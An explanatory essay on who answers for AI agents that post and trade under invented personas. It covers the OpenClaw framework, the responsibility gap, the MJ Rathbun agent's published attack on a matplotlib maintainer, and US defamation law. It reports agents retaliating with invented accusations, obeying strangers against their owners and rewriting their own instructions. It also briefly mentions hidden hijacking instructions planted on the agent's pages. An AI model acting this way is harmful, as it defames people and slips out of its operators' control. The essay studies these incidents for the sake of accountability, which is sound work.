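# Accountability for AI agents that publish and trade under their own names

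## Agents with names of their own and the people behind them

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions through tools and accounts, with little or no human approval of each step. Agents now answer email, write software, post on social networks and sell goods. Many work under a persona, meaning a name, a character and a set of accounts that belong to no living person. Accountability for such an agent means people can find out what it did, trace the act to a person or company, and get a remedy from them.

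Accountability for AI agents became a public issue in February 2026, when an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer software maintainer. It came up again in September with a marketplace sale involving Muse, Meta's personal agent. No jurisdiction counts an AI agent as a legal person, as the actuary James Li notes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* (2026), so any lawsuit has to be against a human or a company.

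### How such an agent is put together

The best-documented agents of this kind run on OpenClaw, an agent framework, which is software that connects a model to memory, tools and accounts. OpenClaw is free and open-source, and it runs on the user's own machine. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created it under the name Clawdbot. After a trademark complaint from the AI company Anthropic, it became Moltbot and then OpenClaw within about a week. By March 2026, according to Li, it had more than 260,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub.

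The language model only turns text into more text and keeps nothing between calls, so the framework has to supply the agent's whole identity as text with each call. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists the files involved: SOUL.md for the persona and tone, IDENTITY.md for the name, USER.md for a description of the user, AGENTS.md for the operating rules, and MEMORY.md for long-term memory. When a message arrives, the framework sends it to the model together with these files. The model's output may include a request to use a tool, such as running a command or sending an email. The framework carries out the request, returns the result to the model, and repeats the cycle until the model produces a final reply.

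The character file is short and in plain English. OpenClaw's default *SOUL.md* template begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It tells the agent to have opinions, be resourceful, and check before taking public actions that nobody requested. The operator, the person or organisation that sets the agent up and keeps it running, can rewrite all this in a minute. The agent can rewrite it too, and the template ends by inviting it to do so. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, note that their agents could edit even their own operating instructions. After some weeks it may be hard to tell which lines the operator wrote. OpenClaw recommends keeping the files under version control, which would at least date each change.

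Written rules of this sort restrain an agent only weakly. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority warns in *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) that prompts telling an agent to get human approval are not fail-safe, and advises operators to enforce approval in the surrounding system instead. OpenClaw's security guidance, however, assumes one trusted operator, and by default the software runs commands on that operator's machine without asking for approval. So if no human checks the commands, someone has either chosen that setting or left the default in place.

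A timer called a "heartbeat" lets the agent act when nobody has written to it. By default, it starts a new turn every 30 minutes and gives the model a checklist. OpenClaw's *Quick decision guide* also describes automations, for jobs with their own schedules, and standing orders, which give an agent permanent authority for a defined kind of work. It is less certain how independent this makes agents in practice. Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to break them. Scheduled jobs often failed to run, humans initiated most of the actions, and the agents rarely used the timers to pursue a goal unless someone told them to. The study used the models and buggy software of February 2026, so it probably underestimates how independently agents act today.

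Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a web page by the Northeastern University group behind that experiment, describes agents that set up their own email without instructions, but the group's paper reports that creating the accounts took significant human assistance and that reliable self-configuration was the exception. A person who helps with a sign-up may leave behind a phone number or network address that makes the agent easier to trace. Banks and card companies also usually require proof of identity to open a payment account, but a cryptocurrency wallet requires none because it is essentially a pair of cryptographic keys that any program can generate. In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, the bioethicist Adam Schiavi lists creating such a wallet among the things agents can already do.

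### Ada, and who controls what

Ada, an invented example, is an OpenClaw agent with a social media account, a drawn portrait and a cheerful manner. An illustrator set it up on a rented server. Every morning an automation starts a turn in which Ada writes and publishes a post about design. During the day, its heartbeat picks up replies and orders for the posters Ada sells through an online marketplace. The profile does not include the illustrator's name or the fact that Ada is a program.

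| Party | In Ada's case | Controls | Can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the model and sells access to it | The model's training, its usage rules, the operator's access | Text that reaches the model; billing details |
| Framework maker | The OpenClaw project | Default settings and template files | Its own code and the bugs that users report |
| Operator | The illustrator | Character file, tools, accounts, choice of model, the off switch | Everything on the server |
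| Platform | The social network; the marketplace | Whether the account may post or sell | Sign-up details, logins, posts, messages |
| Counterparty | A customer who buys a poster | The decision to deal with Ada | The name, the posts, Ada's replies |

The company that rents out the server is also involved. It has a record of the customer and can switch the machine off, though it may not know what runs there.

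Model developers can see more than many users realise. IMDA points out that an agent's messages, and the files and emails it can access, may all be sent to the developer as context. But an operator can easily limit what any one developer sees. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies so that none could see everything the agent was doing, according to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. If an operator downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home, its developer may see nothing.

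The operator has the fullest record. OpenClaw stores transcripts of each session on the operator's disk, and according to IMDA, the framework's separate log goes by default to a temporary folder that empties whenever the computer restarts. So the best evidence about a harmful post may be on the computer of the one person with a reason to delete it. A hosted agent such as Muse is different because one company can develop both the model and the framework and keep the logs itself.

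The operator also does not have sole control of what the agent does. *Form Without Function* (2026) documents that the standard setup on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has each agent fetch an instruction file from the platform's server every 30 minutes and follow it. Whoever edits that file steers every agent that fetches it. Strangers have some influence too. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, one agent disabled its owner's email setup at the request of someone else who had no authority over it. The researchers ask who was at fault, listing the person who asked, the agent, the owner who had set no access controls, the framework's developers and the model's developer, but leave the question open.

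### Whose name is on the post

A post signed "Ada" can come about in more ways than one, and the signature alone does not show which.

Most of the time Ada acts under its own name. The model produces the text, the framework publishes it, and the illustrator may never have read it. If the illustrator also lets Ada answer email from a personal address and sign with the illustrator's real name, readers know whom to complain to, but they may wrongly assume that the illustrator wrote or at least approved the words. OpenClaw's default character file has a rule for this, which instructs the agent to "speak as yourself in group chats" unless the user asks it to post on the user's behalf. The illustrator could also type a post by hand and publish it as Ada, in which case a human wrote the post but can blame the agent for it.

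Humans posing as bots may be common. On The Shamblog, Scott Shambaugh, the maintainer whom MJ Rathbun attacked, cites a Tsinghua University estimate that 54% of activity on Moltbook came from humans masquerading as bots. Shambaugh adds that the figure may include people who prompted a real agent to post something, so not all of that activity was necessarily forged. Human and agent authorship seem hard to separate, since an operator can dictate a post, suggest a topic, approve a draft, or reply "respond how you want".

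Sound security practice can make the person behind an agent harder to identify. IMDA advises operators to give an agent dedicated accounts and credentials in place of their own, and OpenClaw's security guidance warns against mixing personal and company identities on one machine. Both are right about the risk, since an attacker who takes over an agent gains access to every account it can reach. But a dedicated account under an invented name removes the most obvious link between the agent and its operator. The security advice doesn't require operators to be anonymous, and a separate account can still name the person responsible.

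### Four questions

Suppose Ada falsely claims in a post that a rival shop sells stolen designs, and in the same week takes payment for a poster that never arrives. Deciding who is accountable then means answering four separate questions.

Attribution means working out who did something, and it takes two steps. The first is to establish that the post came from Ada and not from an intruder or a human at the keyboard. The second is to trace Ada to the illustrator.

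The question of disclosure is whether the other side knew it was dealing with an AI. A customer who took Ada for a person may have trusted its promises differently.

Liability is the question of who must pay or put things right. The answer may well differ for the rival shop and the customer, because different laws govern false statements and sales.

And who can stop it?

The answers can involve different parties. The social network can suspend Ada within minutes without learning who runs it. A customer may know that Ada is a program and still have nobody to ask for a refund. The illustrator may be liable for the post but unable to remove the copies that other accounts have made. Schiavi, writing in Undark, would combine most of these roles in one "human-of-record", a publicly named person who sets the limits of what the agent may do, has an absolute right to switch it off, and remains answerable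 even when it exceeds those limits. This would simplify matters greatly, but it depends on operators giving their names.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that there is always somebody to blame. Andreas Matthias named this argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). It starts from the premise that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. Ordinary machines fit this principle because the manual specifies what the device will do, which transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. If someone burns down a house with a normal candle, the user is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

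A machine that learns upsets this division because its rules change while it runs. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing a missed meeting and the loss of a great deal of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented that particular wait, and nobody ordered it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or live with harms for which no one can justly be held responsible.

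The argument seems to fit today's agents better than it fitted lifts. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies it to agents, arguing that an agent may depart from its user's prompt through misalignment, fabricated facts, errors or instructions that a third party has planted, and that neither users nor developers have complete control over it. HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026), an essay on the MJ Rathbun affair, applies the same reasoning to an agent's published words. It suggests that where no human decided what the agent would say, it may be better to hold people responsible for creating or running the system than for the statement.

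Opinions on the gap range from what *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls fatalists, who think nothing can close it, to deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, gives the reply most relevant to Ada. It argues that people can be responsible for harm even if they had no control at the moment it happened. A driver who knows he has epilepsy, drives anyway and injures a cyclist during a seizure is responsible because he knew the risk, weighed it and chose to drive. Similarly, the illustrator did not know that Ada would accuse a rival of theft, but did know, or should have known, that agents publish false statements, and chose to let Ada publish without reading its statements first.

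According to the chapter, there may still be a gap in accountability where the harm was unforeseeable. For an agent that posts and sells, this gap looks small and is getting smaller, because each publicised incident adds to the harms an operator should foresee.

Calderonio (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Start Button Problem* by starting with the machine. He imagines an automated car factory that does nothing until a human presses a button, and argues that whatever follows depends on that human act. He then supposes that a part is missing and the robots improvise a different car. He allows that it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button wholly responsible for that outcome. The thought experiment gives a reason to look for a human at the start of the chain, but it does not settle how much of the blame that person should carry or how much belongs to the people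 who built the factory.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that an autonomous system may have no human operator, and calls for ways to hold the AI itself to account, or its owner "if one can be found". One of the Bau Lab's agents, Flux, hints at such a case because it came into being through a conversation with another agent and not through human setup. Even so, Flux took part in an experiment whose researchers had arranged the machines, the accounts and the models. When an agent creates another agent, the human choice is one step further back. After enough of these steps, or if the operator abandons the agent while the server keeps running, finding the human may become hopeless, even though one was involved at the start.

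The Cambridge chapter illustrates the difference with chewing gum. If you step in some, somebody dropped it and deserves a reprimand, but you cannot find out who. The chapter also describes the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987 after several people had each failed at something, and the hard part was working out their shares of responsibility. Most disputes over agents like Ada will probably resemble one of these cases, in which people lack evidence and then a way to enforce a claim against the person it points to. Li identifies the same weakness from the insurer's side. In Li's view, the principle that owners answer for their agents is settled, but the audit trail is thin and the same agent may behave differently the next time. Li's main legal example, a lawsuit over the hiring software of the company Workday, concerned a defendant whom everyone could identify, whereas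 Ada's customers would not know at the outset whom to sue.

Accepting the gap as an excuse would also give people a reason to supervise their agents less. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that if liability depended mainly on culpability, those who design and operate agents could blame the agents' autonomy, and could escape liability by failing to control them. The illustrator who reads every post before it goes out would then be in a weaker legal position than one who reads none.

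## The MJ Rathbun case: an agent publishes an attack on a software maintainer

On 10 February 2026 a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Volunteers maintain the library, which is downloaded about 130 million times a month. The account used the persona MJ Rathbun. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) noted the crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on its profile, which suggested a link to OpenClaw. A reader of The Shamblog traced the profile picture to Mary Jane Rathbun, a Smithsonian zoologist who studied crustaceans and died in 1943, so the name did not identify anyone who could answer for the account.

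The proposal was a pull request, GitHub's term for a set of code changes that a project's maintainers can accept or close. It replaced a function that joins columns of numbers with a faster equivalent in three files. Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132* keeps a partial copy of the request, which cited speed-ups of 24% and 36%. Both figures came from the project's own description of the problem, written by Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers. He says on The Shamblog that describing the improvement and running the benchmarks took him longer than making the change would have. He deliberately left the coding undone as a "good first issue" to help a beginner learn how the project works.

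matplotlib also had a rule that any new code needs a human who can show that they understand the change. According to The Shamblog, AI coding tools had caused a surge of poor contributions, and volunteers were struggling to review them all. The rule saves their time, and it also means that each contribution comes with a person who can explain it. MJ Rathbun's request came with nobody, and Shambaugh closed it with the remark that the issue was for human contributors. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth having, so they would not have accepted it from anyone.

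### The attack and the apology

The agent described what it did next in a blog post dated 11 February, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026). It queried GitHub for Shambaugh's profile and past contributions and found at least seven accepted performance improvements. It compared one of these, a 25% speed-up, with its own 36% and called the difference hypocrisy, although Shambaugh had measured the 36% himself. Then it wrote an article about him, published it on its website and posted a link under the closed request. The first link was wrong, so it deleted the comment and tried again. By its own account, all this took about two hours, including the original coding.

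The article, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", was about 1,100 words long. It argued that Shambaugh felt threatened by AI and had closed the request to protect "his little fiefdom". According to The Shamblog, the agent had also searched the wider web for personal information about him, and it presented invented details as fact. The article was correct that Shambaugh had closed the request because of who sent it and not because of any fault in the code, but its claims about his motives were guesswork. Shambaugh calls the article defamatory, though whether a court would agree depends on which of its statements count as factual.

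Rathbun's post listed lessons, including "Research is weaponizable", and next steps, such as watching whether Shambaugh "doubles down" and documenting future incidents to build a case for AI contributors' rights. No such campaign followed. The agent published an apology within about two days, and Shambaugh knows of no further attacks, but the original article stayed online.

Shambaugh replied with a post on 12 February. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. This is only his impression, but it fits the fact that readers who saw only the agent's version had no easy way to check it.

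The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and printed quotations that Shambaugh had never written. His blog blocks AI scrapers, and he guesses that a chatbot made up the quotes when it could not open the page. Ars withdrew the article and admitted that AI had generated the quotes, and its reporter apologised. In his third post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh cites this as an example of accountability working as it should. Readers knew which publication and reporter to blame for the fake quotes, but they did not know whom to blame for the agent's article because it carried only the name of a dead zoologist.

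### What the operator reported

Six days after the attack, the person running MJ Rathbun published an anonymous statement on the agent's blog. Shambaugh had asked anyone who claimed the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of its accounts. Posting the key would show that the person controlled the account but not who they were, and a statement on the agent's own blog shows much the same. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment", meant to test whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software.

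The agent ran on OpenClaw inside a sandboxed virtual machine, which is a simulated computer walled off from the operator's files. It had its own accounts, and the operator switched it between models from several companies. The sandbox protected the operator's personal data, but it didn't protect anyone else because the agent still had full use of a GitHub account and a public website.

In a statement quoted by The Shamblog, the operator described telling the agent to set itself scheduled reminders for a daily routine of looking for mentions, finding projects, writing fixes, opening pull requests and answering comments. The operator also told it to blog often about its work and its dealings on GitHub, so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages. A blog post about a rejected pull request was therefore part of the job, but if the statement is true, nobody had asked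 the agent to be hostile. The operator supervised it minimally and sent "five to ten word replies". When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. In the statement, as Shambaugh quotes it, the operator also writes "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Read literally, that would contradict the denial, but the line comes between two other denials, so a "not" is probably missing.

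The statement came with the agent's character file, SOUL.md, which says near the top, "Your a scientific programming God!" Its instructions are to push back when right ("Don't stand down"), say bluntly what is wrong ("Call things out"), always support free speech ("Champion Free Speech"), and not let humans or AI "bully or intimidate you". It is fairly easy to see how these lines could have led to the article. A model playing a programming god had its code rejected without a technical review, and it already had a blog. The only line that discourages such an attack is "Don't be an asshole", which is soon followed by "Everything else is fair game".

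The file the operator published also lacks the default template's instruction to check before taking unrequested public actions. That omission may have mattered more than the boasting, since a request for approval would have put the draft in front of a human. But the operator habitually answered "dont ask me", so they might not have reviewed it.

Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. Getting a model to misbehave usually takes a jailbreak, an elaborate prompt that gets around its safety training. MJ Rathbun's file contains no jailbreak and only describes, in plain English, a rude and self-confident programmer.

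### Did anyone order the attack?

In his fourth post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh considers three explanations for the article. He puts the probability at 75% that the agent wrote and published it without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator ordered it or foresaw it and let it through, and 5% that there was no agent and a human wrote the text or manually generated it with a chatbot. These are the personal estimates of a careful victim, who did not calculate them.

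Nearly all the forensic evidence bears on that last 5%. Shambaugh downloaded the account's public activity and plotted it, using a method that a reader, Robert Lehmann, had sent him. The account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, longer than any one person could keep typing. The attack came eight hours in. The account also produced research and posts of around a thousand words faster than anyone could by hand. The posts have the usual marks of machine prose, such as dashes, bold type, lists and an unvarying tone, while the operator's statement is rambling and contains spelling mistakes.

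The operator's statement also uses curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts use straight ones, which suggests that the operator wrote the statement in a word processor and pasted it. This is a small clue, and only about how the statement was written. But the evidence as a whole makes it very likely that software produced the attack and that somebody else wrote the statement.

None of this rules out a one-line order from the operator in the eighth hour. Even after such an order, the agent would have kept working at the same intervals and in the same style, and Shambaugh accepts that the operator could have messaged it at any point in the run. He also analyzed the agent's activity by time of day, which might have shown when the human behind the account was awake. But the agent was mostly reacting to other people, so he thinks the pattern reflected when American GitHub users were active.

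Whether the attack was unprompted or ordered therefore has to be judged from motive and testimony. Two points favour an unprompted attack. The agent apologised and left other maintainers alone, which would be odd if a troll were using it, and nobody had much reason to expect a quarrel over array functions to go viral. Shambaugh also takes the fact that the article stayed up after the apology as a sign that no human was monitoring the blog, but an operator who enjoyed the article would have left it up too. The SOUL.md in the operator's statement matches a copy that the agent had posted, apart from some missing lines at the end, but the operator controlled both the machine and the blog, so the match is not independent confirmation.

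The agent's own account is even weaker evidence. In a GitHub comment that The Shamblog reproduces, the agent wrote that guidance to stop arguing with maintainers came only after the incident. It also indicated that it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance. Shambaugh advises against giving the comment much weight.

On the other hand, the operator is anonymous, waited six days, apologised half-heartedly and could have invented the file. Profit is also a possible motive, because somebody launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency an hour or two after the story became popular on the forum Hacker News, though Shambaugh thinks opportunistic strangers launched it.

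Several readers thought he was too ready to believe the agent had acted autonomously. One, commenting on Schneier on Security's *Malicious AI* (2026), pointed out that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. Another, writing as Évelyne under Shambaugh's fourth post, thought the attack differed too much in tone from the rest of the agent's blog. She suggested that the operator was role-playing as the agent, took the rejection personally and used the persona to retaliate. Her case depends partly on her experience that models lose track of much simpler stories, and the SOUL.md, if genuine, explains the tone better than she allows. But her scenario requires only one short prompt, which the public record could not reveal.

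A third objection concerns Shambaugh's argument that ChatGPT or Claude would refuse to write such an article if asked through their websites, so the agent's willingness was alarming no matter who started it. A commenter on his second post at The Shamblog replied that nobody would explicitly ask for a hit piece; they would ask for an emotional response to discrimination, which a model might well write.

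If the attack was unprompted, it is still unclear who made the agent so combative. Shambaugh's 75% estimate covers two possibilities, that the operator wrote the file much as it stands or that the agent gradually rewrote its own character. The operator leans towards the second, saying that the agent spent time on Moltbook early on and that it is unclear when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" appeared. But the free-speech line misspells "amendment" as "ammendment", and language models rarely misspell common words. Shambaugh also counts it among the lines with a distinctly human voice. The operator seems to have written at least that line.

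Private records could settle most of this, especially the session transcripts from before the attack and any version history of SOUL.md. Shambaugh asked for that history, but the operator published only the finished file. An operator can edit transcripts, so the model companies' records would be better evidence, though switching between models scattered those records across companies.

Without those records, the 5% looks about right, and the split between 75% and 20% depends mainly on whether one believes an anonymous person. Shambaugh says the exact scenario does not matter much, because this kind of harassment now takes little effort and is hard to trace either way. That is true for the next target but less true for blame, because, as the commenter on his second post argued, vagueness about who did what lets deliberate abuse pass for a malfunction. Ordering an attack is worse than failing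 to supervise a program. Even on the most innocent reading, this operator gave an agent a belligerent character and a blog, then repeatedly told it not to ask before responding.

### Six days without a stop

The operator knew about the matter early and could have stopped the agent at any time. By the operator's own account, the agent reported the negative feedback after linking to the article, and the operator replied only "you should act more professional". The agent went on offering code to other projects. The operator's statement does not explain the delay in stopping it, and Shambaugh guesses that the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it.

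In his first post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh argued that no central actor can shut such agents down, because they run on free software that is already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. He is right about OpenClaw agents in general, and the OpenClaw project had no way to shut this one down either. But MJ Rathbun depended heavily on GitHub, which hosted its account, its pull requests and the website that carried the attack, so one suspension could have taken most of what the public saw offline. GitHub also had the account's sign-up details and login records, although a careful operator might have left little there beyond a throwaway email address and the location of a rented server. Shambaugh's posts mention no action by GitHub during the six days.

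The model companies could have cut off the agent's access and may have known who was paying for it. They would first have had to notice what it was doing, which was harder because it switched between their models. If some of the models were open-weight and ran on the operator's own hardware, no company could have cut off access to those.

matplotlib's maintainers could have banned the account from their project, and they chose to wait. In a reply on the closed request, Shambaugh told the agent that its personal attacks would normally bring an immediate ban, but that he would hold off to see how a first-of-its-kind situation developed. If his guess about the operator is correct, the victim and the operator both let the agent carry on partly out of curiosity. A ban would have achieved little anyway. The operator's statement argued that maintainers could, at worst, close a request and block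 the account, which overlooks the blog, where the damage happened and where no maintainer had any power.

A reader commenting on the third Shamblog post reported that strangers had tried to sabotage the agent by filling its GitHub pages with hidden instructions meant to hijack it and a string of text that makes Anthropic's models refuse to continue. The string could work only while the agent was running on an Anthropic model. It may also explain why some chatbots stopped when Shambaugh asked them to research his case. He had attributed this to their safety filters.

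Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and demographic that might have identified the person, but he kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt. He had offered to hear from the operator anonymously. After the statement appeared, he asked the operator to shut the agent down and GitHub to keep the account online as a public record. The Shamblog reports that the account then became inactive but does not say who stopped it.

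Nine months later, on 14 November 2026, Matias (2026), a researcher of online communities, linked to Shambaugh's first post while looking for examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation. He expected both deliberate and unintended cases to become more common, and asked whether anyone was collecting them.

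## Who is liable for what an agent publishes

A person whom an agent attacks by name, as MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh, would most obviously sue for defamation, which covers false statements that damage someone's reputation. Defamation law developed around authors and editors, who normally know what they are publishing. Most of the legal difficulty comes from operators who never read their agent's posts and so don't know what it is publishing.

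The AI defamation suits filed so far have mostly concerned chatbots and search summaries, not agents with their own accounts, so applying them to Ada's illustrator takes some extrapolation. Judge Adams's ruling in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a Delaware case, is one of the most detailed American rulings. Under Delaware law, a plaintiff must allege a defamatory statement, its publication to a third party, a reference to the plaintiff, the third party's understanding that the statement is defamatory, and injury. US constitutional law generally also requires fault.

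### The claim against the operator

The statement has to be one that readers would take as fact, whoever or whatever wrote it. Ada's accusation that a rival shop sells stolen designs clearly meets this test, because it is specific, checkable and bad for the rival's business. If Ada had called the rival's posters ugly, the rival would have no claim.

A warning that the author is an AI might affect liability, though. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided by a Georgia court in May 2025, the journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The ABA Journal reports that ChatGPT first responded that it could not open the link, but after more queries produced a false story that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the court's view that a reasonable user like Riehl would not have believed this without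 checking. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before and had read repeated warnings.

An operator would be unwise to rely on a similar warning in Ada's profile. Riehl was an experienced user in a session that had already gone wrong, whereas people who reach a post through a link may never see the profile. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, also expects the court's assumption about readers to become harder to defend as people trust AI more.

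Publication means communicating the statement to at least one person other than its target. This is easier to prove for an agent's blog than for a chatbot, because plaintiffs suing over a chatbot's answer have to find out who else saw it. Adams notes that courts may presume somebody read an article in a periodical. When a public post draws comments, it is hard to dispute that somebody read it.

The publisher is harder to identify. The natural candidate is the operator who gave the agent a website and told it to post, because the agent is not a legal person and so cannot be the publisher. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether the person who deployed an agent authorised what it did, and notes that repeatedly letting an agent do a kind of task can imply authority. Ada's illustrator authorised posts about design, which would easily include a post about a rival's designs.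 The illustrator would have a stronger defence if an intruder had taken over the account.

Unread posts differ most from ordinary ones on the question of fault. A private person suing in the United States usually has to show at least negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care over the facts than a reasonable publisher would have. A public figure has to prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence. Actual malice means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it doesn't require spite.

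Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make things up. The court rejected this because it would make OpenAI liable for every error, however much care it took. Ada's illustrator could try the same defence, but Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done, and Ada's rival could offer plenty. OpenClaw's default character file includes an instruction to check before taking unrequested public actions, Singapore's regulator advises operators to enforce approval in software, and reading one post a day takes a few minutes. Frankfurt Kurnit says the standard of care will probably rise, so running an agent with little oversight may look reasonable now and negligent in a few years.

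Actual malice is much harder to prove against an operator who never read the post. The Supreme Court held in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) that recklessness requires the publisher to have actually had serious doubts about the truth, so carelessness is not enough. This gives operators a reason not to review their agents' posts, but the Court has also treated deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of actual malice. An operator who switched off approvals after a run of false posts would risk such a finding.

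Instructions can also be evidence. An order to make up a scandal about a named person would be nearly conclusive. A character file that encourages bold opinions proves much less, because it isn't about any particular statement. Adams lists other circumstantial evidence that courts accept, including a fabricated or wildly improbable story, a motive to defame, and a refusal to admit a known error.

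Suppose Ada's logs show that it found the rival's licence for the designs before it posted the accusation. Adams explains that when the defendant is an organisation, the plaintiff must prove actual malice on the part of the people responsible for the publication. Software is not a person, so Ada's knowledge may not meet this requirement, even though an employer often has to answer for what an employee knew. Adams notes that there is little case law applying the requirement to AI, so the question remains open.

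A libel claim is stronger if the defendant was warned that the statement was false. The law professor Eugene Volokh argues in Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* that an AI company could be liable even under the actual malice standard if it learns that its software regularly repeats a specific falsehood and doesn't take prompt, reasonable steps to stop it. This argument fits chatbots best because they generate the statement again for each user, so every answer after the warning is a new publication. A blog post is published once, and courts generally look at what the publisher knew at that time. A later refusal to retract it can be evidence of the publisher's earlier state of mind, but only indirectly.

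Under an older rule, a person can be liable for leaving someone else's libel on display. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California appeals court held that a jury could find a tavern owner liable for defamatory graffiti on a toilet wall that the bartender had not removed after a complaint. An operator who leaves an agent's post up after a warning seems at least as responsible, because the operator also deployed the agent that wrote it. How far courts would extend this rule to websites is uncertain. If the agent repeats the accusation in a new post, the earlier warning counts fully against the operator.

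The last element is harm, and the rules on proving it vary. Delaware presumes damage for some serious accusations. Tennessee does not, but its courts accept evidence of emotional distress or lost standing in the community. In England and Wales, the claimant must show that the statement caused or is likely to cause serious harm. Tedone thinks this would be difficult if the only person who saw the statement did not believe it. A business such as Ada's rival may be able to point to lost orders as evidence of harm.

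### The MJ Rathbun article as a test case

Most of the article's known claims are guesses about Shambaugh's motives. American courts usually treat such guesses as opinion if the writer gives the facts behind them and readers can judge for themselves. The article correctly gave the central fact, his reason for closing the request. The charge of hypocrisy is also a judgement, however unfair.

Opinion does not protect a writer who invents the facts it is based on, so the invented details that The Shamblog reports are the best basis for a defamation claim. Each detail would have to be damaging as well as false. A wrong benchmark figure, for example, would hardly hurt Shambaugh's reputation. If the agent had invented a quotation in which he admitted to fearing for his position, it would have turned a guess about his motive into a statement of fact.

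Shambaugh was probably a private figure when the article appeared. The operator could argue that a maintainer who enforces a rule against AI contributors has joined a public debate and is a public figure in that debate. His fame since then should not count against him, because the Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that defendants cannot create their own defence by making someone famous.

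The operator's statement supplies most of the evidence on negligence, including the orders to blog often and to respond without asking. The character file that The Shamblog reproduces also contains the line "Stop hedging with 'it depends.' Commit to a take." That instruction is risky for a program that may present a guess as a fact, and riskier if nobody reads the result. An approval step was the obvious precaution. It was available and would have taken little effort.

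The same evidence would probably not prove actual malice, because none of it shows that the operator doubted a particular statement before publication. The six days after publication look worse for the operator. Shambaugh's reply of 12 February disputed the article, so an operator who read the reply and left the article up had been warned that it might be false. Negative feedback alone would not have been enough to warn them of that.

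Damages might be small, because on a matter of public concern a plaintiff who proves only negligence can recover only for actual injury. The commenters who sided with the agent are some evidence of harm to Shambaugh's reputation, and HIIG adds that search engines indexed the article and that it may feed into later AI-generated text. A claim against this operator therefore looks arguable but not strong, and its main weaknesses would be the same if a human had written the article. The agent's independence would be a poor defence, and a California statute now bars it.

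### Suing the company that made the model

A victim who cannot find the operator may instead sue the model's developer, which is easier to find and has money. Few such suits have been filed in the United States. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted the eighth and ninth in June 2026. According to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*, no US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot as of late 2025.

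OpenAI won *Walters* on three separate grounds. The court found that the output did not state actual facts. It also found that OpenAI was not at fault, because the company's expert testified without contradiction that it made industry-leading efforts to reduce errors. Finally, Walters admitted that he had suffered no damage. Goldman thinks the suit was terrible but draws only limited lessons from it. He notes that if general disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, no suit of this kind can succeed, and that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which a court would judge it.

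Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, has a better case. Customers cancelled contracts after seeing Google search results that falsely said the state attorney general had sued the company, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. One lost contract was worth $150,000, and the company put its total damages for 2024 at $24.7 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers the claim considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company appears to be a private figure with tangible losses. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court without ruling on the merits, because Google had missed a 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court.

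The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta because its AI had falsely placed him at the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him as an adviser on bias. In October 2025 he sued Google over 22 outputs, which included accusations of rape, a fictitious criminal record and a shooting. He had complained publicly about earlier falsehoods since December 2023, and had written twice to Google's legal department before the first of the 22 outputs.

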